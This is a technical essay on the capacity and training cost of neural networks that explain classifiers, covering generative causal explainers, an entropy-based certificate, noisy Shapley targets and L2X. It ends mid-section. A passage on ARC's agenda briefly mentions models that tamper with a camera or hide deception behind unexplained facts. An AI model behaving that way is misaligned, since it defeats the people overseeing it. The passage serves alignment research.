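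Li et al. (2021) explain in *A learning theoretic perspective on local explainability* that the more complex the target is, the smaller the neighbourhood in which a linear model can imitate it. A more complex target therefore requires smaller neighbourhoods or a more complex family of surrogates. They also proved a companion bound on the target's own error on new data, which depends on the same quantities. Under that bound, a target that simple surrogates can imitate over wide neighbourhoods has a better guarantee of predicting well on new inputs.

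Both bounds concern averages, so an individual explanation may be much worse. The bound for explanations also assumes that the examples used to fit the surrogates are separate from those used to train the target. In high-dimensional data such as images, practical neighbourhoods may hardly overlap, so neither bound would give a useful guarantee.

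## A generative explainer trained at five sizes

O'Shaughnessy and colleagues, in *Generative causal explanations of black-box classifiers*, trained a network to explain a classifier by generating pictures, rather than by imitating the classifier as a linear surrogate does. The network has a few adjustable numbers, some of which affect the class that the classifier assigns to the picture. With a classifier that tells handwritten 3s from 8s, for example, one number gradually turns a 3 into an 8, while others change only the slant or thickness of the stroke. A person can vary each number and look at the results to learn what the classifier responds to. The researchers also trained this explainer at five sizes to explain one classifier of clothing pictures.

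### The two networks and their factors

The explainer is a variational autoencoder (VAE), which consists of an encoder and a decoder. The encoder compresses a picture into a short list of numbers called latent factors, and the decoder turns such a list back into a picture. For each factor, the encoder outputs a mean and a standard deviation, and training draws the factor's value at random from that normal distribution. A VAE learns by maximising

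$$\mathcal{D} = \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\,\mathbb{E}_{q(z|x)}\log p(x\mid z) \;-\; \mathrm{KL}\big(q(z\mid x)\,\|\,\mathcal{N}(0,I)\big)\Big]$$

where $x$ is a picture, $z$ its factors, $q$ the encoder's distribution and $p$ the decoder's. The first term rewards accurate reconstruction. The second penalises the encoder when its distribution departs from a standard normal one. Thanks to this penalty, a person can draw factors at random from the standard normal distribution, run the decoder and get a plausible new picture.

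O'Shaughnessy and colleagues divide the factors into two groups. The $K$ causal factors, $\alpha$, should affect the classifier's output, and the $L$ remaining factors, $\beta$, should capture everything else in the pictures. The architecture treats both groups alike, so the difference has to come from the training objective:

$$\max\; I(\alpha;Y) + \lambda\,\mathcal{D}$$

$Y$ is a class drawn at random according to the classifier's probabilities for a generated picture, and $\lambda$ sets the weight given to realistic pictures. The mutual information $I(\alpha;Y) = H(Y) - H(Y\mid\alpha)$ is how much knowing $\alpha$ reduces the uncertainty about the class. Suppose the decoder generates 3s and 8s equally often, so $H(Y)$ is 1 bit. If a positive $\alpha$ gives a 3 with probability 0.9 and a negative $\alpha$ gives an 8 with probability 0.9, the remaining uncertainty is 0.47 bit and the mutual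 information is 0.53 bit. The mutual information would be zero for a factor that changed only the slant.

$I(\alpha;Y)$ has no simple formula for neural networks, so the training procedure estimates it at every step. For the clothing pictures, it draws 100 values of $\alpha$ and 25 values of $\beta$ for each, decodes the 2,500 combinations into pictures and runs the classifier on them. Averaging the class probabilities over the 25 pictures that share an $\alpha$ gives an estimate of $p(Y\mid\alpha)$. This requires the target's output probabilities and their gradients with respect to the input, but not its hidden activations. After training, the encoder computes a picture's factors from the picture alone.

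The weight $\lambda$ matters because the two terms can conflict. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues show this with a linear decoder that has two causal factors and a classifier of points in the plane. The classifier responds only when both coordinates are positive. When $\lambda$ is small, both factors move points in the same diagonal direction, which changes the classifier's output the most but describes the data badly. A larger $\lambda$ makes the two directions differ more.

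Their simplest example shows why the target's size is a poor guide to the size of this explainer. The target is a linear classifier of $N$ features, and the data form a round Gaussian cloud. They prove that the best linear decoder then has a causal factor that points exactly along the classifier's weights. The classifier has $N$ weights, but the decoder has $N^2$, because its other $N-1$ factors must reproduce the rest of the data. For a small digit image with 784 pixels, the classifier has 784 weights and the decoder has 614,656.

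### From 8 to 64 filters

The capacity experiment used Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of greyscale 28-by-28-pixel pictures of clothing. The target classified T-shirts, dresses and coats with 95.2 percent accuracy. The explainer had $K=2$ causal factors and $L=4$ others. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues varied the number of filters in each convolutional layer of the encoder and decoder, where a filter is a small set of weights that the network applies at every position in the picture. They kept the number of layers fixed and tried several values of $\lambda$ at each size.

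| Filters per layer | Encoder parameters | Decoder parameters | Total | Share of the classifier's parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 6,916 | 4,937 | 11,853 | 1% |
| 16 | 17,916 | 13,969 | 31,885 | 3% |
| 32 | 52,204 | 44,321 | 96,525 | 8% |
| 48 | 102,876 | 91,057 | 193,933 | 16% |
| 64 | 169,932 | 154,177 | 324,109 | 27% |

The totals and the shares are arithmetic; the researchers give only the encoder and decoder counts.

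With few filters, the explainer could not reach satisfactory values of both $I(\alpha;Y)$ and $\mathcal{D}$ at once. With $\lambda$ at about 0.013, the smallest explainer, which had 8 filters, still separated the factors roughly into the right groups, since changing the first causal factor changed the classifier's output and changing the first of the other factors did not. But its generated pictures only weakly resembled the training pictures. The largest explainer, which had 64 filters and was trained with the same $\lambda$, separated the factors and also generated pictures that looked like the training data.

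The smallest explainer mainly failed at drawing clothes. This still harms the explanation, because people must look at the pictures to work out what a factor means. If a factor turns one grey blur into another and the classifier's output changes from "dress" to "coat", a person learns that something in the blur matters but can't tell whether it is the sleeves or the width. A different form of explanation might have needed far less capacity for the same classifier.

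The illustrations do not show how good the explanations were at 16, 32 or 48 filters. The researchers plotted both terms of the objective for every size, but neither term measures whether a person would understand the factors.

### Counting the classifier's parameters

The classifier has 1,198,979 parameters, calculated from its list of layers. The first convolutional layer has 320, the second has 18,496, the dense layer has 1,179,776 and the output layer has 387 for three classes. The explainer that worked was therefore about a quarter of the classifier's size, and the one that failed was about a hundredth.

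These ratios are a poor guide to how expressive the networks are. The dense layer holds 98 percent of the classifier's parameters because it has a separate weight for each pairing of its 9,216 inputs with its 128 units. If the designers had averaged each filter's output over the whole picture before this layer, as many image networks do, the layer would have had 64 inputs and the classifier 27,523 parameters. It would probably still have classified clothing reasonably well, but every explainer except the smallest would have had more parameters than the classifier, and the largest nearly 12 times as many.

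Convolutional layers reuse each weight at many positions, so a network with few parameters can still do a lot of computation. The 64-filter decoder has 13 percent of the classifier's parameters but does about 64 percent as many multiplications per run, roughly 7.6 million compared with roughly 12 million.

In the NeurIPS reviews of *Generative causal explanations of black-box classifiers*, one referee asked what happens to the explanations when the explainer is much smaller or much larger than the classifier. The referee thought that explaining an ImageNet classifier would require a network of similar capacity, and added that with a black box nobody can know whether the explainer is too small or too large. All the explainers in the capacity experiment had far fewer parameters than the target, so the experiment answers part of the question about smaller explainers and none of the question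 about larger ones.

### A certificate of sufficient capacity

O'Shaughnessy and colleagues propose a way to tell whether an explainer is large enough without knowing anything about the target's size. They ask how often someone who sees only $\alpha$ could guess the class. The best strategy is to name the most probable class, and its average error is

$$\pi = \mathbb{E}_\alpha\big[1 - \max_y p(y\mid\alpha)\big]$$

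If this error is small, the causal factors contain nearly everything that determines the class of a generated picture. The training objective already includes $I(\alpha;Y)$, so bounding $\pi$ in terms of it takes no extra computation.

The bound comes from information theory. Feder and Merhav (1994), in *Relations Between Entropy and Error Probability*, derived the smallest entropy that is compatible with a given error of the best guess. Their curve consists of straight segments, and for errors up to one half it gives

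$$H(Y\mid\alpha) \ge 2\pi, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \pi \le \tfrac{1}{2}H(Y\mid\alpha)$$

with entropy in bits. The *Analytical Bounds between Entropy and Error Probability in Binary Classifications* (2012) credits a piecewise-linear bound of this kind to Kovalevskij. Hellman and Raviv (1970), in *Probability of Error, Equivocation, and the Chernoff Bound*, had already proved the inequality $\pi \le H/2$ for any number of classes. The later result is stricter only for errors above one half, which are of no use in a certificate.

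The proof starts with two classes, where the entropy is 0 when the error is 0 and 1 bit when the error is one half. The entropy curve is concave, so it lies above the straight line $2\pi$ between these points. For more classes, Hellman and Raviv merge the most probable class with another one. The entropy of the original classes equals the entropy after merging plus the pair's probability times the entropy of the choice within the pair. They apply the two-class bound to that choice and repeat the merger until two classes remain, which gives the result. The inequality is linear, so it still holds after averaging over $\alpha$.

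To use the bound, one needs the remaining entropy $H(Y\mid\alpha) = H(Y) - I(\alpha;Y)$. With $M$ classes, $H(Y)$ is at most $\log_2 M$, so

$$\pi \;\le\; \tfrac{1}{2}\big(\log_2 M - I(\alpha;Y)\big)$$

as long as the right-hand side is at most one half. On the clothing pictures, O'Shaughnessy and colleagues obtained $I(\alpha;Y) = 1.03$ nats. A nat is the unit of information for natural logarithms, and dividing by $\ln 2$ converts it to bits:

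$$\frac{1.03}{0.693} = 1.486 \text{ bits}, \qquad \log_2 3 = 1.585 \text{ bits}, \qquad 1.585 - 1.486 = 0.099 \text{ bit}$$

The error is therefore at most 4.95 percent, which agrees with their figure of 5 percent. It would reach that maximum if two classes were equally likely for 9.9 percent of the values of $\alpha$ and the class were certain for all the others, because the guess would then be wrong on half of that 9.9 percent of draws. If the remaining 0.099 bit were instead spread as evenly as possible, the error would be about 1.1 percent, the lower bound given by Fano's inequality.

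O'Shaughnessy and colleagues conclude that the causal factors explain at least 95 percent of the classifier's behaviour. They suggest using a larger explainer if the bound is too high for the purpose.

### How the certificate can mislead

The calculation is correct, but it only covers pictures that the decoder generates. A decoder could store one picture of each type of clothing and use $\alpha$ to choose among them. If the classifier were certain about all three pictures and the decoder chose each equally often, $I(\alpha;Y)$ would be 1.585 bits and the bound on the error would be zero. Storing the pictures takes 2,352 numbers, fewer than half the parameters of the smallest decoder in the experiment. Despite the zero bound, this explainer would reveal almost nothing about how the classifier treats the thousands of other pictures in the dataset. A decoder might also learn faint patterns that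 change the classifier's output without changing the garment.

The data-fidelity term $\mathcal{D}$ rules out these solutions, so a high $I(\alpha;Y)$ is informative only when $\mathcal{D}$ is also satisfactory. The procedure in *Generative causal explanations of black-box classifiers* for choosing $K$, $L$ and $\lambda$ first trains the explainer on $\mathcal{D}$ alone, adding factors until $\mathcal{D}$ stops improving. It then converts the factors into causal ones one at a time, raising $\lambda$ after each conversion until $\mathcal{D}$ is close to its earlier value, and stops when $I(\alpha;Y)$ levels off. Because that earlier value comes from a network of the same size, an explainer too small to draw sharp clothes even when trained on $\mathcal{D}$ alone can still match it. A fairer test would compare $\mathcal{D}$ across sizes, as the capacity experiment does.

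The certificate also doesn't cover the encoder, because the estimate of $I(\alpha;Y)$ draws the factors at random. A decoder could therefore have a good certificate even if its encoder often assigns a coat the $\alpha$ of a dress. Explaining a real photograph requires running the encoder to get the photograph's $\alpha$. If a simple rule is to recover the classifier's decision from that $\alpha$, the encoder must perform most of the classifier's computation, for the reason given earlier about explainers with weak readouts.

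O'Shaughnessy and colleagues did test an explainer of their usual size on real pictures. They encoded each validation picture, replaced one factor with a random value, decoded the result and ran the classifier on it. Accuracy fell substantially when they replaced a causal factor and hardly at all when they replaced any other. A referee of *Generative causal explanations of black-box classifiers* noticed that replacing the second causal factor reduced accuracy less than replacing the first, even though the second carried more information about the class. Factors can therefore rank differently by mutual information on generated pictures than by importance on real ones. Running the same test on all five explainers would have checked capacity more directly than the certificate did.

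A low value of $I(\alpha;Y)$ is harder to interpret, and a larger network may not raise it. There may be too few causal factors, or $\lambda$ may be so high that the classifier has little effect on training. Training may also have stopped too early or converged to a poor solution.

The classifier can also cause a low value. Suppose it always gives its preferred class a probability of 0.8 and the other two 0.1 each, and suppose $\alpha$ determines the preferred class exactly. The remaining entropy is still 0.92 bit, so the certificate allows an error of up to 46 percent, even though anyone who knows $\alpha$ could always name the preferred class. This is because the bound applies to a class drawn from the classifier's probabilities, and no explainer can predict that draw with certainty.

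Uneven classes cause a further problem because the formula replaces $H(Y)$ with its maximum, $\log_2 M$. If 90 percent of pictures belong to one class and 5 percent to each of the other two, $H(Y)$ is only 0.57 bit. Even if $\alpha$ determines the class completely, subtracting 0.57 from 1.585 leaves about 1 bit, which corresponds to an error of about 50 percent. The sampling procedure already estimates $H(Y)$, so using that estimate instead of $\log_2 M$ solves the problem.

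Sampling limits the certificate for classifiers with many classes. An estimate based on 100 values of $\alpha$ can never exceed $\log_2 100 = 6.64$ bits, the most information that identifying one of 100 values can provide. A classifier with 1,000 equally common classes has an entropy of 9.97 bits, so the estimate leaves at least 3.32 bits unaccounted for. On Feder and Merhav's curve, that is compatible with an error of 90 percent, however good the explainer is. Certifying an error of 5 percent would take at least 933 values of $\alpha$ and, with 25 pictures for each, more than 23,000 pictures. One could do this once after training, but a noisy estimate during training would still give the explainer a poor learning signal.

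Small samples also bias the estimate upwards, because with only 25 pictures for each $\alpha$, chance makes the class look somewhat more predictable than it is. The bias is probably small where the classifier is nearly always certain. But in the clothing example the estimate is only 0.07 nat below its maximum, so even a small bias would change the bound noticeably. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues used 2,500 values of $\alpha$ and 500 of $\beta$ for their linear examples, and using the same numbers here would make a certificate more trustworthy.

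### The price of a larger explainer

The experiment gives reasonably good evidence that an explainer can be too small, but it contains no example of one that was too large, whether because it took too much time and energy to train or because it overfit. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues state only that too much capacity makes training slower and more energy-intensive. They do not report training times for the five sizes, and the largest explainer was the better of the two they illustrated.

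A larger explainer may add only a modest amount of computation in this case. Each training step runs 2,500 generated pictures through both the decoder and the classifier, and the classifier requires the same computation for every explainer. In the forward pass, each picture takes about 12.1 million multiplications with the 8-filter decoder and 19.6 million with the 64-filter decoder. The largest explainer therefore needs only about 60 percent more multiplications per picture than the smallest, although it has 27 times as many parameters. Actual running times also depend on the hardware and the backward pass.

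Sampling takes more time. Verhoeven, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *[Re] Replication Study of 'Generative causal explanations of black-box classifiers'*, reimplemented the method and timed it. On the three types of clothing, the classifier took about 3 minutes to train, an ordinary VAE about 4 minutes and the explainer almost 24 minutes. For the digits 3 and 8, the explainer took over 34 minutes, 29 times as long as the classifier. The ordinary VAE had the same architecture as the explainer, so most of the added time came from estimating $I(\alpha;Y)$, which the researchers identified as the bottleneck in all their experiments.

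### Little follow-up on the capacity test

Verhoeven and colleagues reproduced the main results at the original size, but they did not repeat the five-size experiment or test the certificate. They implemented the procedure for choosing $K$, $L$ and $\lambda$, but had to decide for themselves when a value had leveled off. For the digits 3 and 8, their version selected $K=1$, $L=9$ and $\lambda=0.001$, whereas the original researchers used $K=1$, $L=7$ and $\lambda=0.05$. They found no significant difference between the results. The method evidently tolerates some variation in these settings, at least on easy data, so the procedure may not identify a single best configuration.

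No later study appears to have used mutual information in this way to choose an explainer's capacity. One practical obstacle is that comparing sizes requires retraining the explainer at each size, with several more runs each time to search over $K$, $L$ and $\lambda$.

Verhoeven and colleagues' attempt to explain a text classifier shows how much the data can matter. Their classifier labelled film reviews as positive or negative with 84 percent accuracy and took under 3 minutes to train. Training a VAE to generate reviews took more than 5 hours, even before they trained it to explain the classifier. When they added the mutual-information term, the model stopped improving on that term within three epochs (passes through the training data) and never separated the causal factors from the others. They suspected the cause was known difficulties with text-generating VAEs, whose decoders tend to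 ignore the latent factors, so the failure is not clear evidence of insufficient capacity. It does show that a generator can be slow to train and hard to use as an explainer even when a classifier for the same data is quick to train.

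## Overfitting and training cost in larger explainers

None of the five explainers that O'Shaughnessy and colleagues compared was clearly too large, so evidence about overfitting and excessive training cost has to come from other work.

An explainer overfits when it matches its training inputs closely but gives poor explanations for others, or when it reproduces noise in the explanations it was trained on. Ordinary classifiers overfit mainly because labelled examples are scarce. An explainer learns from the target model, which can label any number of inputs, but useful training data is still limited because the inputs must be realistic. A chest X-ray classifier will return an output for random pixels, but an explainer trained on random pixels learns little about X-rays, and a hospital has only so many of those. Each run of the target also takes time or money, and an accurate explanation of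 a single input can take thousands of runs, so people often train explainers on rough, noisy estimates.

An explainer can be trained on fairly few realistic inputs. In *FastSHAP*, Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021) trained a network to output Shapley values for the regions of a photograph. They repeated the training on fractions of Imagenette, a dataset with 9,469 training photographs in ten classes. With a quarter of the photographs, the explainer still beat most other methods by a large margin on versions of the deletion and insertion tests. With a tenth, about 950 photographs, it remained competitive. However, the explainer started from an image network already trained on the much larger ImageNet.

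### InterpNET's hidden layers

Barratt (2017), in *InterpNET*, reported overfitting in a system that explains bird classifications in English. The data were 11,788 photographs of 200 species, each with ten sentences that people had written about distinctive features such as a white belly. A pretrained network turned each photograph into 8,192 numbers, and a small classifier predicted the species from these numbers. The explainer was an LSTM, a recurrent network that here writes a sentence one word at a time. It received the activations of every layer of the classifier, joined into one list. For a classifier with one hidden layer, the list was

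$$r(x) = [\,x,\; h(x),\; y(x)\,]$$

where $x$ is the 8,192 image features, $h$ the hidden layer and $y$ the class probabilities. Barratt trained the classifier first and then the explainer, without letting the second stage change the classifier.

The table shows how closely the sentences matched the human ones on three automatic scores, where higher is better.

| What the explainer received | METEOR | BLEU | CIDEr | Classifier accuracy |
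|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class probabilities only | 35.0 | 55.6 | 68.3 | 81.3% |
| All layers, 1 hidden | 36.1 | 58.7 | 73.5 | 81.5% |
| All layers, 2 hidden | 37.9 | 62.3 | 82.1 | 79.0% |
| All layers, 3 hidden | 31.7 | 47.3 | 54.3 | 76.7% |
| Image features only | 32.2 | 48.2 | 55.5 | 81.3% |

According to Barratt, too few hidden layers give the explainer too little information, while too many lead to overfitting. He also thought overfitting was probably why the classifier's accuracy fell.

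This is only indirect evidence about the explainer's size, because it comes from varying the classifier's depth. The LSTM's design stayed the same, although each layer added to the classifier lengthened the LSTM's input and so increased its number of input weights. A classifier that misidentifies species more often also passes worse information to the explainer, which could lower the scores without any overfitting.

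One comparison in the table does favour Barratt's account. With three hidden layers, the explainer received the same image features as the explainer in the last row, plus everything the classifier had computed from them, but scored lower on all three measures, so the lower scores can't be due to missing information. The explainer may have overfitted, or the longer input may have made training harder. Scores on the training photographs would help to tell which happened, since an overfitted explainer would score well on them and a badly trained one would not, but Barratt gives only test scores.

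The scores also don't measure faithfulness. The people who wrote the sentences were describing birds rather than the classifier's reasons, so an explainer can score well by mentioning a white belly that the classifier ignored. Barratt suspected that the explainer that was given only class probabilities had memorised the best sentence for each species.

### Noisy explanation targets

Noise in the training targets is less harmful than one might expect, provided that it averages out. In the earlier example, the dog's head had a Shapley value of 0.60, the average over two orders. A cheap estimate picks one order at random and returns either 0.50 or 0.70. If the explainer outputs $e$ for the head, its expected squared error against this estimate is

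$$\tfrac12(e-0.5)^2 + \tfrac12(e-0.7)^2 = (e-0.6)^2 + 0.01$$

The error is smallest when the explainer outputs the true value, 0.60, although no single estimate equals 0.60. The noise only adds 0.01 to the error, whatever the explainer outputs.

Covert, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Stochastic Amortization*, show that this holds generally. If $\tilde a(x)$ is the noisy target for input $x$, $\bar a(x)$ is its average over repeated estimates, and $N$ is its variance, then

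$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert e(x)-\tilde a(x)\rVert^2 \;=\; \mathbb{E}\,\lVert e(x)-\bar a(x)\rVert^2 + N$$

Since $N$ doesn't depend on the explainer, training can reduce only the first term. When the estimates are unbiased, $\bar a(x)$ is the true explanation, so with unlimited data the best explainer of any given architecture is the same as it would be with exact targets.

An explainer trained on biased estimates learns the bias, and making it more expressive only lets it copy the bias more exactly. Covert and colleagues compared three ways of estimating Shapley values. SGD-Shapley often had the smallest squared error but was substantially biased, and explainers trained on its estimates were less accurate than the estimates themselves. The other two methods were unbiased or nearly so, and explainers trained on their estimates were more accurate than those estimates.

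Covert and colleagues used KernelSHAP to estimate one noisy set of Shapley values for each Imagenette photograph from 512 masked copies of it. They trained an explainer with 105 million parameters on these estimates and tested it against estimates from a million copies. The explainer's squared error was about the same as KernelSHAP's with 20,000 copies, roughly 40 times as many as the training targets used. The explainer can be more accurate than its training targets because similar photographs have similar explanations, so fitting many of them together averages out much of the noise.

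Later work uses even noisier targets that take less compute to produce. *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trains explainers for reinforcement-learning agents on targets that come from a single sample. This can remove the need for a separate model to supply the value of each subset of features.

### The price of noise when data are limited

With a finite number of inputs, the noise doesn't average out completely, and a larger explainer can fit more of what remains. Least-squares regression shows this most simply. Suppose an explainer outputs one number, computed as a weighted sum with $p$ adjustable weights, and that some choice of weights gives the true explanation exactly. We fit it to $n$ noisy targets, each with independent noise of variance $\sigma^2$. The total squared noise is $n\sigma^2$ on average, and each adjustable weight absorbs $\sigma^2$ of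 it. Averaged over the training inputs, the fitted explainer's squared distance from the true explanation is therefore

$$\text{excess error} = \frac{\sigma^2 p}{n}$$

With $\sigma^2 = 1$ and $n = 10{,}000$, the excess error is 0.01 for an explainer with 100 parameters and 0.1 for one with 1,000. The training loss, which is the average squared distance from the noisy targets, is $\sigma^2(1-p/n)$, or 0.99 for the smaller explainer and 0.90 for the larger one. Choosing by training loss alone would therefore select the larger explainer, even though its excess error is ten times as high.

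Covert and colleagues prove a similar result for linear explainers trained by stochastic gradient descent, which adjusts the weights after each example. If the input features are uncorrelated and have unit scale, and the noise level is the same for every input, the noise term in their bound is $4\sigma^2p/(n+1)$ after $n$ examples.

A larger explainer can be better because a smaller one may be unable to represent the true explanation. Suppose that, without noise, the best 100-parameter explainer has an error of 0.05 and the best 1,000-parameter explainer has none. For a target model of any size, the smaller explainer then has a lower total error with 10,000 inputs (0.06 against 0.10), but the larger one has a much lower total error with 100,000 inputs (0.01 against 0.051).

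When training an explainer, a hospital can also query the target again and average several estimates for the same input. Most classifiers lack this option, since a hospital can't easily get a hundred independent diagnoses for every X-ray. With $k$ estimates per input, the variance falls to $\sigma^2/k$ and the excess error to $\sigma^2p/(nk)$. Four estimates for each of the 10,000 inputs would reduce the larger explainer's error from 0.1 to 0.025. Spending the same queries on new inputs would have the same effect in this formula and would also cover more cases, so repeated estimates make most sense when realistic inputs are scarce. Covert and colleagues leave open how best to divide queries between new inputs and repeated estimates.

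### Large networks often do better than the formula suggests

The formula assumes that the explainer has fewer parameters than targets and is trained until the fit is as close as possible. Large neural networks often violate both assumptions. Covert and colleagues' explainer had 105 million parameters. Its training set had 9,469 photographs, each with 196 patches and ten classes, which gave it about 18.6 million numbers to predict. A least-squares fit with that many free weights could generally have reproduced all the noise in the targets, yet this explainer was far more accurate than its targets.

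Two precautions presumably helped limit overfitting. The explainer started from the trained classifier's weights, and the researchers kept the version with the lowest error on held-back photographs, which training reached in fewer than 25 passes through the data. In practice, a network trained this way can move only a limited distance from its starting weights, so it behaves as if it had far fewer adjustable parameters than it does.

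A high parameter count alone is therefore a poor reason to reject an explainer. The noise in the training targets and the number of inputs still matter. The explainer's error fell when its targets became more accurate, and Covert and colleagues warn that very noisy targets could prevent useful training. They used only one size of explainer for photographs, so their experiment doesn't show whether a smaller one would have done as well.

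Loss on held-back data is a better guide to how large an explainer should be than any parameter count, even when the held-back targets are noisy. Unbiased noise adds the same expected amount to every candidate's validation loss, so with enough held-back inputs, the candidate with the lowest loss is the closest to the true explanations. The noise in the validation targets must be independent of the noise in the training targets, or explainers that memorise the training noise will score better than they should. This partly answers the earlier worry about choosing an architecture by its agreement with a sampling method. Agreement is a fair basis for comparison as long as the sampling method is unbiased, even if it is noisy.

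Low squared error doesn't guarantee useful explanations. Covert and colleagues also trained explainers to output Banzhaf values, a variant of Shapley values that gives every subset of features equal weight. The explainers had lower squared error than their training targets but ranked the features less accurately. A few photographs with large scores dominated the loss, and the explainers could achieve low loss by predicting values near zero for most of the others. Rescaling the targets to a common size improved the rankings, even though it slightly biased the targets.

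Pretraining can also give an explainer knowledge unrelated to the quantity it is meant to estimate. In a related experiment, Covert and colleagues trained a network to predict how much each picture in a training set improves a model's accuracy. Its scores had a correlation of 0.81 with the true values, compared with 0.58 for its training targets, which used five samples per picture. Averaging 100 samples per picture should give a correlation of about 0.95, if the sampling errors are independent. Yet the network ranked a deliberately mislabelled picture below a correctly labelled one 98 percent of the time, compared with 94 percent for the 100-sample estimates.

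Covert and colleagues suspect that the network benefited from using the raw images, since the estimates came from a simpler model working on precomputed features. The network may have learned to recognise wrong labels on its own. This helps with cleaning a dataset but introduces error when the goal is to find the true scores.

### Queries and passes over the data

Enlarging an explainer may add little to the total computation when the training targets take many queries to compute. In *Stochastic Amortization*, one run of the explainer takes about 21.3 billion arithmetic operations, and one run of the classifier takes 17.6 billion. Training runs the explainer forward and backward, which takes about three times as long as a forward run. One pass over the data therefore takes as much computation as 3.65 classifier queries per photograph, and 25 passes take as much as 91. The training targets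 take another 512 queries per photograph, for a total of about 603. An explainer that needed twice as much computation would raise the total to about 694, an increase of 15 percent. Sampling also took up most of the training time of the generative explainer in the previous section. Memory can be a tighter limit than computation for an explainer as large as its target.

Stored targets require queries to the explained model only when they are first computed, however many passes the explainer makes over them. Jethani and colleagues draw new masks on every pass, so the explainer never sees the same noise repeatedly, but each extra pass needs more queries. With this method, if a larger explainer needs more passes to converge, it also needs more queries. Covert and colleagues found that the two approaches reached similar accuracy for the same total computation. *Fast Shapley Value Estimation* (2023)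 found that its method, which trains on estimated Shapley values, took less training time than Jethani and colleagues' method on tabular data, despite needing more passes. It also found that its method took more time on images, where it needed more masks.

Queries take far more compute when each one involves training a model. *Fast-DataShapley* (2025) trains an explainer to score how much each training example contributed to a prediction, which requires models trained on different subsets of the data. To reduce the compute needed, it treats groups of examples as single units or replaces some values with averages from earlier rounds. Either shortcut could bias the targets, and further training would not remove the bias.

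### When training pays for itself

Jethani and colleagues published timings that allow a break-even calculation. On Imagenette, their explainer took 146.49 minutes to train and 0.04 minutes to explain 1,000 photographs. KernelSHAP needed no training and took 1,089.50 minutes for the same 1,000. The explainer therefore saves about 1.09 minutes per photograph, and the number of photographs at which it has repaid its training time is

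$$N = \frac{146.49}{1.08950 - 0.00004} \approx 134.5$$

The explainer is faster overall from the 135th photograph. The method also trains a surrogate to imitate the classifier on masked photographs. Training the surrogate took 73.22 minutes, and it is unclear from the published figures whether the 146.49 minutes of training time includes this. If it doesn't, the break-even point is 202 photographs. Leaving out the surrogate's training time, an explainer that took twice as long to train would break even at about 269.

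The break-even point depends heavily on the dataset and the method used for comparison. On CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training pictures in this experiment, training took 693.57 minutes and the break-even point was about 1,530 pictures. GradCAM, which computes a heatmap from the classifier's gradients, explained 1,000 Imagenette photographs in 0.30 minutes. The trained explainer would have to explain more than 560,000 photographs to match GradCAM's total time. GradCAM doesn't estimate Shapley values, but it did almost as well on the deletion test, with a score of 0.52 against 0.51 (lower is better), and somewhat worse on the insertion test, with 0.74 against 0.79 (higher is better).

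These timings also compare explanations of unequal quality, since KernelSHAP's maps were noisy at its default settings. By Covert and colleagues' figures, producing the training and validation targets and training the explainer took about as much computation as 6.7 million classifier queries. KernelSHAP needs 20,000 queries per photograph to reach similar accuracy, so the same computation would explain about 340 photographs directly. Training an explainer is not enough by itself for someone who needs greater accuracy than it can reach, whereas direct computation can keep improving with more queries.

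### Whether finding an explanation must cost more than training the model

All these explainers output lists of scores. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a research organisation that works on the theory of AI alignment, wants a more ambitious kind of explanation. This would be a formal argument that accounts for a model's behaviour using approximate reasoning instead of strict proof, and people would not need to be able to read it. If a model predicts that a camera will show a smiling face, for example, the explanation should be specific enough to show whether the model is predicting that a person will be there or that someone will tamper with the camera.

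ARC's *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* argues that finding explanations of a model's behavior may take no more computation than training the model. ARC hopes that an explanation needs no more parameters than the model it explains. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters, so an explanation of why "happy" and "smile" are correlated in its output would then need at most 175 billion. If people found models by trying parameters at random, and could check a proposed explanation quickly, finding an explanation of that size would take no longer than finding the model. The same would be true of a search that improves the model through small random changes, if each change required only an equally small change in the explanation. ARC thinks the reasoning could probably be extended to gradient descent. A developer could then build up the explanation during training, using about as much computation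 as the training itself.

ARC gives a counterexample to its own starting point. In the Game of Life, cells on a grid switch on and off according to rules that take perhaps 200 bits to write down. One particular pattern of 250 cells may be the only cause of a regularity in the results, so describing the pattern can take more bits than describing the rules, and more complicated patterns would take even more. ARC answers that such a pattern can produce a strong regularity only if it often appears by chance, in which case a search that uses as much computation as the simulation should also find it. ARC therefore conjectures that finding an explanation takes no more computation than finding and running the model, but its main support is that it has found no clear counterexample to the conjecture.

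The conjecture can't hold for every definition of an explanation, since exact Shapley values are intractable even for logistic regression. ARC's version depends on a definition that tolerates approximation, and the argument works only if someone supplies a suitable one. The argument also relies on building the explanation while the model trains, but most people who train explainers start with a finished model and may not have its weights.

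ARC's overview of its work lists further problems. ARC needs every possible behaviour to have an explanation, so that none is a mere coincidence, and it must deal with weights whose only explanation is that they match an average in the data. Matolcsi, who worked at ARC until January 2025, expands on the second problem in *Obstacles in ARC's agenda: finding explanations* (2025), a critique that ARC recommends. In internet text, "Obama" often follows "Barack", and a model may simply store this fact. But if an explanation may accept some facts without accounting for them, it might also accept that the model always behaves well when asked, which could hide deception. Matolcsi also argues that an explanation of limited size needs some way to decide which phenomena to cover, and that nobody knows how to do this.

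In a 2026 comment on Matolcsi's post, an ARC researcher wrote that the plan had become more concrete. ARC now aims to explain everything that follows from computation alone and to accept unexplained facts only about the data. For a structured network with a trillion parameters, it hopes to find one explanation with roughly a trillion parameters that helps answer typical questions about the network. The explanation would not have to include unstructured details, because an estimator would handle them by spending more computation. Very specific questions might need extra information. The researcher thinks this removes the problem of dividing capacity among the phenomena to be explained, though a similar choice remains about which facts of the data to model. ARC could test its approach to those facts once it can explain networks in purely computational settings, which it can't yet do.

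## Selector networks that reveal the answer through the choice of features

An explainer can do well on new inputs without explaining the target if it solves the target's task itself and encodes the answer in its choice of features. This can happen when the explainer outputs a mask and a second network, trained alongside it, predicts the target's output from the masked input. *Learning to Explain* (2018) introduced L2X, a well-known method of this kind.

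### How L2X trains two networks together

L2X uses a selector and a predictor. The selector scores each of an input's $d$ features, and L2X keeps the $k$ highest-scoring features, where the user chooses $k$. The predictor receives the input with all other features set to zero and is trained to reproduce the target's class probabilities, so it acts as the readout.

The aim is to maximise $I(X_S;Y)$, the mutual information between the kept features $X_S$ and the target's class $Y$. Computing it requires the probability of each class given only the kept features, which is intractable for most models. L2X uses the predictor's output $g$ instead, which gives a lower bound:

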